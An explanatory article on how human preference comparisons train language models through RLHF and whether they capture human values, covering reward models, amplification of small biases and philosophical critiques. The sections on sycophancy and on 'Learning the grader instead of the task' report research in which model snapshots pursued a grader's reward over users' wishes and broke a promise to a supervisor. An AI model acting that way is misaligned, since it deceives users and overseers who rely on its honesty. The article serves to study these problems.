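# Human preference data as a proxy for human values

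## How comparisons between responses train a model

Preference data record which of two or more AI responses people chose, ranked higher or scored higher. These people, called raters, are contractors, volunteers or ordinary users whose judgments help a developer train or evaluate a model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use the data to train a predictor of human judgments, then train the language model to produce responses that the predictor scores highly.

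Writers on AI often describe the outcome as alignment with "human preferences" or "human values". In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted this habit and claimed only that their own model matched the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves. Whether preference data justifies the broader description depends on what happens to a judgment between the rater and the finished model.

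### Origins

Early work on the method used simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognize good behavior but cannot easily write a formula for it. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better, which took three to five seconds to answer. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

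Five years later two companies applied the scheme to general-purpose language models, which handle many requests that, unlike a backflip, have no plain standard of success. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used their judgments to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Raters preferred the output of a small InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gathered two collections of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For one, raters asked the model for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, so that training could steer the model away from such responses.

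### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a tenant asks a model, "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" The model has already learned roughly what a good answer looks like by imitating examples that people wrote. It generates two responses. Response A lists five numbered steps in a confident tone. Response B is a short paragraph that warns that the law varies by place and asks where the tenant lives. A rater reads both and picks A.

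The rater often isn't the person who wrote the prompt. In the OpenAI project, contractors mostly judged responses to other people's prompts and had to infer what the writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors could get this wrong. At Anthropic, the raters wrote the prompts themselves, and each conversation continued from whichever response the rater chose.

The database stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. To save effort, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 such pairs per prompt.

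The developer fits a reward model to these pairs, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The developer usually builds it by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a number. Fitting adjusts the model until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this. The developer can then use the reward model to score responses that nobody has read, since asking a person about each one would cost far too much.

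In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used in this stage had no human labels, so the rater's choice of A affects the answers future tenants get only through the reward model's scores. That choice raises the scores of A and of any answers the reward model treats as similar to A. Those might be answers that give practical legal steps, use numbered lists, or sound confident, and the label does not record which.

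Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It relies on the same assumption about how choices relate to scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey of the statistics involved, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### From choices to scores

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Under it, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

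P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater picks A. If A's score is 1.1 higher, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.333), or 75%. The formula also works in reverse, giving the score gap from how often raters pick A. If they pick A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

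Adding 100 to every score changes none of these chances. Comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, so a score of 3 doesn't mean that a response is good, and it doesn't measure how much anyone values it. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores until the answers their contractors had written averaged 0. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, their choices also don't show how a good answer about deposits ranks against a good answer about something else.

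The formula predicts raters' choices well. Bai and colleagues sorted pairs of responses by the difference in their scores and checked how often the rater had chosen the higher-scoring one. For a reward model fitted to helpfulness data alone, the rates closely matched the formula's predictions. For one fitted to both helpfulness and harmlessness data, raters chose the higher-scoring response slightly more often than predicted. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, fitted reward models to four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. The scores therefore mostly captured preferences that the raters shared, at least within one company's pool of contractors.

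The model fits well but makes some strong simplifications. It gives each response a single score for all raters. If 60% of raters choose response A over response B, the gap between the two scores is the same whether every rater leans slightly toward A, or 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly dislike it. Liu and colleagues describe variants that give each rater a separate reliability or scoring function, and warn that ignoring differences between raters can bias the estimated reward.

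The formula also multiplies odds across comparisons, so if raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, it predicts odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, that they prefer A to C. No set of scores fits raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The formula doesn't account for careless mistakes either, because the predicted chance of choosing the worse response shrinks toward zero as the gap in scores widens. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that contractors answered at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of any choice at 95%. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that preferences drift during and after labeling and vary with context and framing, and that a reward model reduces tone, honesty, length, taste and much else to one number.

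### Why a small lean in the labels matters

Even a reward model that predicts choices accurately can carry a language model a long way from the mix of responses its raters would have picked. The reason is in the training objective. Developers ask for high reward, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model:

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence, in full) measures how far the probabilities of the various responses have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. Without the penalty, training tends to find responses that exploit mistakes in the reward model. For this objective mathematicians can write down the best possible result exactly. For each response y to a given prompt:

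probability of y after training = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model is the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

Suppose raters prefer numbered lists to equally good prose 60% of the time, so the score gap is the logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. The starting model uses lists in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 4. With β at 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The new odds are 14.4 to 1, so the model now uses lists in about 93.5% of its answers, even though raters chose prose 40% of the time.

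The same arithmetic for weaker leans, always starting from a style used 20% of the time:

| Raters' choices | Score gap | Share after training, β = 1 | Share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% to 48% | 0.080 | 21.3% | 35.8% |
| 55% to 45% | 0.201 | 23.4% | 65.0% |
| 60% to 40% | 0.405 | 27.3% | 93.5% |

These figures describe the optimum of the training objective, which actual algorithms only approximate. A developer can also set β higher to weaken the amplification, and in real data style never varies alone. The amplification is also why RLHF works as well as it does, because a modest preference for correct or courteous answers grows by the same factor as a preference for lists. But a developer who finds a bias of a few percentage points in the labels cannot assume that the trained model's bias will be equally small.

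When a user asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may have rewarded hedging as a result, and the reward model may have learned to score it highly.

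*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the general condition under which training strengthens a behavior, using the example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear rather than the truth. Under light optimization, sycophancy grows if sycophantic responses earn a higher average reward than responses that correct the user. Under heavier optimization, the exponential gives more and more weight to the very highest scores, so a few sycophantic responses with extreme scores can make sycophancy more common even though corrections score better on average. Average label quality therefore doesn't reliably predict the effects of heavy optimization. A simpler technique, in which the developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, carries a related risk.

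### Learning the grader instead of the task

Training could go wrong even when the score is accurate, if a model learns to pursue the score itself instead of what the score is meant to measure. Such a model would behave exactly like one that tries to help its users for as long as the grader rewards what users want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish a model that tries to satisfy its grader from one that tries to satisfy users. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents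 reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies then wrote comprehensions measures whether the grader's or the users' supposed preferences had more influence. The documents must set the grader against users because a model that has learned only what the grader rewards might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

The researchers applied this to four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The snapshots often favored the grader's preferences over those of users and of OpenAI's leadership, and on average this tendency increased from the early snapshots to the late ones. When the documents put users in conflict with leadership, with no grader involved, the gap between those two changed comparatively little. So the training had not simply made the model more sensitive to what any authority wants.

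A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

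In a reasonable test, the method mostly identified which party the team had deliberately trained each model to please, though less reliably for the model trained to please users. The evidence comes from a single training run and short coding tasks. The grader was an automated code checker rather than a reward model fitted to raters' choices, so the findings apply to preference data by extension. Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a kind of grader, and their explanation, that tracking the grader is useful under almost any reward, does not depend on where the reward comes from. If they are right, even a flawless record of raters' preferences could train a model to aim for approval.

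### Human comparisons in 2026

Automated graders like o3's now do much of the grading that raters once did. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. Liu and colleagues think such checkable rewards complement RLHF rather than replace it, because a checker covers a narrow notion of quality and cannot score tone, style or general helpfulness. According to Lambert, preferences are used when there is no right answer, for example when judging which of two poems is better.

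In AI feedback, a language model compares the responses instead of a person, sometimes guided by a list of written principles. This is much cheaper, and Liu and colleagues report that it can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue, though many systems keep some human judgments as a reference. Statistically, the AI's judgments are a proxy for human ones, so any doubt about what human comparisons record also applies to them, and the AI judge adds its own biases.

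The division of work between people and AI judges in training the latest models is not public. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls the collection of human data one of the most opaque parts of the process and notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. More is known about the money involved. A small contract for human comparisons costs around $500,000, and Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes between paired responses, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026.

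Developers also write down how they want models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Raters or AI judges still have to turn that specification into labels. Lambert points out that the large companies keep this step private, so outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the specification its raters received.

### Four links from a value to a reward

Anyone who reads a reward model as a record of what people value is relying on a chain:

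value → preference → judgment of the responses shown → recorded label → reward

The rater in the deposit case may value honesty and care that tenants get back what they are owed. Those values alone don't determine whether to prefer A or B, because that depends on what the rater believes each response would do for the tenant. Preferring something on one occasion is also different from valuing it.

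Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. The rater might have most liked a response with both the five steps and the warning about local law, but wasn't shown one. As Lambert notes, the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Raters also judge only what they notice. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, yet the raters often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, a problem they could have found by clicking.

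Turning a judgment into a label discards more information. Anthropic's interface let raters say how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal. Christiano and colleagues split ties evenly between the two clips and threw away the pairs that contractors said they could not compare. To save money, OpenAI had a single rater label most comparisons, although its raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a different rater would have given the opposite label for roughly one pair in four. At Anthropic, researchers and raters agreed on about 63% of a sample, where chance would give 50%.

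In the last step, the reward model has to extend the labels to responses that nobody rated. Bai and colleagues tested this step by splitting their data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one and used the other as an independent check. The two scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the later gains appeared only in its scores. The close match between score gaps and choice rates also held for ordinary responses but failed at the much higher scores that long training reaches. Where the match does hold, it is good evidence for this last step only, because a reward model would be just as well calibrated if every rater had chosen by length alone.

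## The difference between a preference and a value

Papers on alignment often treat "preference" and "value" as interchangeable. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. These percentages are rough. The sample was drawn from papers citing four well-known works, including those by Christiano, Ouyang and Bai, so it leans toward preference methods. Two people scored each paper, and the team reports overall agreement of about 85%, but its figures for individual questions average about 70%. Even after a large correction, most of the sampled papers would still skip the step from values to preferences.

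### Four notions that come apart

A choice is an act, such as clicking on response A. This is what a preference dataset records.

When people judge options against a criterion, they answer a specific question, such as which response is more helpful or more accurate. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. For example, a locksmith can judge one lockpick better than another without wanting any burglar to have it.

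An all-things-considered preference is the ranking a person reaches after weighing everything that seems relevant, including the effects on other people. The word "preference" alone can also mean a disposition to choose something or liking it more.

A value is a standard that someone uses in making choices and cares about for its own sake, so it is "not merely instrumental". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) adopts this definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor and gives the example of picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. Checking that the place is open is a practical matter, whereas looking for somewhere intimate reflects something the person values in friendship.

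Now suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. Response A praises the letter in graceful prose. Response B warns, in clumsy sentences, that the opening is dull and should go. The rater also finds the opening dull, and values honesty, but picks A because it is better written. The pick could easily change with the question:

| Question put to the rater | Likely pick |
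|---|---|
| Which response is better written? | A |
| Which response is more honest? | B |
| Which response is more helpful? | A if "helpful" means pleasant to read, B if it means likely to get the user an interview |
| Which response should the user receive, all things considered? | A or B, depending on how much honesty matters here |

The rater's values are the same in every row. If the question was about writing, A is the correct choice and has no bearing on honesty. If the question was simply which response is better, there are several possible explanations. The rater may have decided that honesty matters little for a cover letter, in which case they did prefer A, all things considered. The polish of A may have distracted them from a flaw they would care about on reflection. Or they may not have noticed that A was flattery. The dataset entry is the same in all these cases, and would also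 be the same for a rater who doesn't care about honesty.

A single preference doesn't prove that a rater lacks a value. Evidence that the rater values honesty would come from a pattern of choices, such as choosing the more honest response whenever two are equally well written.

### The argument against preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that alignment research has built on the wrong notion. They call the view they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

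1. People act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences, and a utility function can represent those preferences. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.)
2. A rational agent maximizes expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is, and designers should build and analyze AI systems by that standard.
3. Aligning an AI system with one person means having it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
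4. Aligning it with many people means having it satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Most approaches to alignment, in their view, assume at least two of these.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that a preference only orders two options and contains no reasons. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, using concepts such as honesty, humor or health, and they model this in three stages. The rater evaluates each response by several standards, here honesty and style, then weighs the standards against each other to rank the responses, and then decides. Someone who sees only the decision cannot tell how the rater would choose in a new situation. If the rater chose the more stylish response because a cover letter is a minor matter, the same rater might pick the clumsy, honest response when a user asks about chest pain.

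A further premise is that people sometimes cannot weigh their values to a verdict, because they cannot always compare the options that different values favor. A utility function ranks every pair of options or scores them equally, so it can represent such people only approximately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the second thesis, arguing that a rational agent may leave some pairs unranked. They add that expected utility theory explains how to pursue preferences but not which ones are worth having.

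The theses about alignment then lose their support. One person's preferences shift with context, experience and company, so there is no single set for a system to match. Adding up many people's answers also requires knowing what the answers were about. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, the total measures expected enjoyment, not whether users think the copying is acceptable, all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards.

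Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for preference data because they hold that RLHF raters already judge responses against standards such as helpfulness. On their reading, a model can learn these standards from the labels, but it is a mistake to describe the result as alignment with anyone's preferences. They also accept a single score for narrow tasks, such as travel planning or math homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another.

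The premise about new situations is the weakest. A reward model does more than store orderings, because it starts out as a language model, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that language models may already approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. A reward model could therefore generalize from a rater's choices to new situations based on something close to the rater's reasons. Testing whether it does would take more than one comparison between graceful flattery and clumsy honesty.

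Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences "bundle values with other signals indiscriminately", including impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. A person who ranks career above relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. Economists have tried to fix this by discarding choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, or by asking what people would prefer with full information. But someone must first decide which conditions disqualify a choice and what full information includes, and Edelman and colleagues point out that preferences alone cannot settle that. Researchers also need a view about values to choose which comparisons to collect. To learn whether someone values integrity, for example, they must already know that a conflict between truth and kindness would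 reveal it.

### The case for comparisons

Defenders of preferences can answer that although a single choice bundles many things, a large set of choices can separate them. Suppose the rater scores every response from 0 to 10 for honesty and for style, and picks the higher total. Response A gets 3 for honesty and 9 for style, and Response B gets 7 and 4, so the rater picks A by 12 to 11. On its own, this choice looks like indifference to honesty, but a statistician with many of this rater's choices, between responses that differ in honesty and style by varying amounts, could work out that the two count equally without the rater ever mentioning either.

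Utility theory generalizes the point. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent any ranking of uncertain prospects that meets four conditions:

- The person can rank any two prospects, ties included.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Their preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities.
- Mixing the same chance of some other outcome into two prospects doesn't change which one they prefer.

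The theorem applies whatever the reasons behind the ranking. Someone who cares about honesty, loyalty and good prose, and always reaches a consistent verdict, has a utility function just as a miser does. One argument that people ought to be consistent is that anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money.

Comparisons can also capture what people cannot put into words. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes Bai and colleagues' rationale that RLHF suits intuitions "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". A rater may recognize condescension but be unable to define it, much as Christiano's contractors could recognize a good backflip. A method that required raters to state their reasons would lose this knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves argue that concepts such as helpfulness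 don't reduce to observable features. If anything, this is a reason to have people judge examples.

The theorem's utility function is no sign that a ranking expresses values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many kinds of behavior trivially maximize some utility function, including doing nothing at all. A rater who always picks the more flattering response is also coherent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reply that people with gaps in their rankings can avoid being led into a loss by a series of trades if they refuse anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

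The statistical answer to the bundling objection is stronger, but it works only if honesty and style vary separately in the dataset and raters notice both. Comparisons can carry a lot of information about values, but whether a particular dataset does depends on how its developer collected it.

### Whose judgment a label records

It also depends on whose standard the rater was meant to apply. Coyne distinguishes three roles a developer might give raters. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence role, they supply information the designers lack, either about facts, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, or a community's views, such as whether it finds a word offensive. In the authority role, they act as a "mini-legislature". If they are a representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed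 to defer to them, their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it matches some outside standard.

What counts as an error in a label depends on the role. Suppose ten raters compare the responses about the cover letter, and six pick A:

| Role of the raters | When picking A is an error | What the 6-to-4 split means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The designers would have picked B | Either the six or the four misjudged what the designers would pick |
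| Giving evidence about a fact | B assesses the letter more accurately | Weak evidence that A is more accurate |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | The rater misreports their own view | Perhaps 60% of the community favors A |
| Exercising authority | The rater misclicked or misunderstood the question | A wins a majority vote, and the four who picked B made no mistake |

The checks that developers run on labels therefore suit some rater roles and undermine others. Comparing raters with an answer key written by the designers makes sense when the raters' role is to extend the designers' own judgment. If the raters are meant to act as a poll or a legislature, the same check would remove the independent views that the developer set out to collect.

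Adding raters also helps only in some roles. If 11 raters are judging a question of fact and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. Larger panels do better still, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If the raters all tend to favor graceful prose, their errors are no longer independent and the gain shrinks. The calculation does not apply where raters exercise authority, because there is no fact for the majority to be right about.

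Coyne finds all three roles in published work, though usually not named as such. In InstructGPT, the role is mainly extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they favored applicants who agreed with their judgments when hiring raters. Bai and colleagues come closer to evidence, since they let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a method Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, in which a developer decides which groups of raters should determine a model's verdicts, and in what proportions.

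These classifications change what earlier figures mean. Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed on about 63% of a sample. If the raters' job was to extend the researchers' judgment, more than a third of those labels were errors, but if it was to exercise authority, the figure doesn't measure error. If InstructGPT's raters did what OpenAI hired them to do, their labels record what they thought the researchers would prefer, so even flawless labels would be poor evidence of what the raters themselves value.

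Coyne recommends splitting the task into a separate process for each quality. Designers could settle matters of tone, knowledgeable raters could check facts, and a representative panel could decide how a model handles political controversy. This would separate honesty from style in the cover-letter case, but Coyne acknowledges that someone in one of the three roles would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

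### Asking people for their values

A developer could ask people for their reasons instead of inferring them from labels. Klingefjord and colleagues designed a procedure for this, moral graph elicitation, and tried it with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

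A chatbot running GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. People tended to answer with rules or slogans, so the chatbot asked what good a rule protects. It also asked when the participant had lived by the rule, or whom they admired for doing so and what that person paid attention to. It then used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, leaving out anything that was only a means to an end. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied with it.

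The card format separates different meanings of the same word. For example, one card that fits under "honesty" is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another is about choosing words the listener will not misread, and a third is about speaking in line with one's authentic self.

Participants then compared values by reading stories, written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and saying whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation, and the arrows together form the moral graph. The researchers found the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed for web pages, in which a value gains more from improving on a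 highly ranked value than on a low-ranked one.

The process took about 15 minutes per person and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 97% of participants arrived at a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. Those who began with ideological statements were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among women who had considered or had an abortion. It rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can surface expertise, but it is one case based on 60 conversations, about 13 of which produced that value.

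The percentages measure how satisfied people were with the process, not whether they would produce the same cards a month later or choose in line with them. Klingefjord and colleagues had also not yet trained a model on the graph. One option they propose is to have raters score how well each response follows a card. This would again rely on human ratings, but raters would judge responses against a criterion that anyone can read.

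### Thick models and their limits

Philosophers call "good" a thin concept because it expresses approval and little else, and "honest" a thick one because it also describes the person or act. Edelman and colleagues borrow the word "thick" for their thick models of value, and their main worked example is the moral graph. A thick model specifies what form values have but leaves open which ones people hold, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people write.

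Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to give values a structure by limiting what counts as a value. The first is to restrict what a value can be about, for example by excluding "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means. The second is to count a norm only if some community accepts it in practice. The third is to test whether a candidate holds up from many people's standpoints, as honesty tends to. The fourth is to admit a value only if it improves on another. They want this structure to replace both preferences and plain written principles, because a principle such as "be helpful" doesn't specify what helpfulness involves or how it relates to harm.

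*Full-Stack Alignment* concedes that thick models are still mostly theoretical. The critique and the remedy also come from overlapping groups. Zhi-Xuan, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman were all core contributors to that paper, so their agreement isn't independent support. A stricter format also excludes some answers. Someone who writes "abortion is murder" may be stating a moral conviction, but the chatbot conducting the interview treats it as a slogan and looks for something else beneath it. Participants mostly accepted the result, but the same chatbot had led the conversation and proposed the wording.

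People's answers about values, like their comparisons, depend on how they are asked. Klingefjord and colleagues used stories written by GPT-4 and designed to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and that finding out how much will take more work. Edelman and colleagues raise a similar worry about written values in general. When these come out of long conversations with an AI system, it is hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from what the system suggested and they accepted. Coyne notes that very small differences in a question's wording can substantially change people's answers.

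A values card therefore cannot be used to judge whether a rater's choices reflect their values. It is additional evidence with a different weakness, because a comparison omits the rater's reason, while an interview may introduce a reason the rater didn't have. If the rater of the cover letter says that honesty matters most but keeps choosing graceful flattery, we cannot determine what they value from either the interview or the choices.

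### Instructions as a signal

Once a model is in use, the instructions people give it are another source of evidence about what they value. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, lists instructions separately from preferences, interests and values as a target for alignment. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, among them honesty, care and being faithful to what people intend. The company writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must understand human intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't address. On that view, instructions are incomplete evidence of what people value.

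OpenAI's updated Model Spec has a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The change is smaller than the new headings suggest, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar.

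The user with the cover letter might write, "Please just tell me it's fine." That request is better evidence of what the user wants at that moment than any stranger's choice between two responses, but it doesn't show whether the user cares more about reassurance or about getting the interview.

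## What the options shown to raters leave out

A rater's option set is the set of responses they can choose from on a given occasion. If all the responses are the same in some respect, the rater's choice gives no information about their preferences in that respect, however strong those preferences are.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, illustrate this with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose a rater scores replies on warmth and on religious content, with a weight w on religion. The choice between two replies then depends on

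score(A) − score(B) = (warmth of A − warmth of B) + w × (religious content of A − religious content of B)

If both replies are secular, the last bracket is zero and w drops out. A devout rater and a rater who dislikes any mention of religion would then make the same choices, and a million more comparisons of this kind wouldn't distinguish them. This doesn't depend on the simple formula, because any two ways of scoring that agree about secular replies fit such data equally well.

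A reward model fitted to these choices will still assign a score to a religious reply. That score comes from how the underlying language model happens to generalize, not from any rater's judgment of such a reply.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separate two things that a preference dataset contains. Its measurable preferences are the features on which the paired responses differ, so that choices could reveal a preference about them. Its expressed preferences are the features that predict which response raters chose. They find both in three steps:

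1. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes data as combinations of a few recurring features, then learns 32 features from these differences. A typical pair differs on about four of them.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 further pairs, and the team drops any description that doesn't track its feature.
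3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance that raters choose a response, holding the difference in length fixed.

The method doesn't use the raters' choices until its third step. Across seven datasets, the features improved on chance in predicting those choices by an average of 67% as much as a conventional reward model did. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons for which raters had written down their reasons, at least one of the features active in the pair matched the stated reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly picked inactive features. So the method finds much of what drives choices, but not all of it. It also covers only subjective conversations, because the team removed prompts with correct answers, such as math problems.

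Two of the datasets show how much the differences between responses depend on the way a developer generates them. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 language models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment had one model write several responses that reflected diverse values, and these differ in content, for example in whether they bring up social justice or recommend practical steps over a change of mindset. The projects also used different raters and languages, so this isn't a clean experiment, but Movva and colleagues think the sampling is the likely cause of the difference.

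Some of the expressed preferences are large. The figures below are changes in a response's chance of winning, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by users of the Arena site) | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
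| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses practical steps over mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 |

LMArena's users voted against refusals, while Anthropic's raters voted for them. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena examples and found that the refusals were typically correct responses to toxic requests, and that the competing response often complied. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest cases and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. But the votes compare refusing with complying, so we can't tell from them how the same users would have judged a response that declined and offered something harmless instead.

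The figure for sustainability is the easiest to misread. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political center or on the left. The data therefore measure a preference about irrelevant mentions of sustainability, but a reward model could wrongly extend the penalty to questions where the topic matters. All these effects are correlations, so a feature's figure may reflect something that tends to accompany it, but a reward model can still learn from the correlation.

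### How little the candidate responses vary

Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment because they suspected that the responses usually shown to raters were too similar. To test this, they compared what people choose with what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, on topics such as travel or writing, and chose among four responses. Two leaned toward opposite ends of some dimension of values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer.

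The analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). People's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but in every country a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

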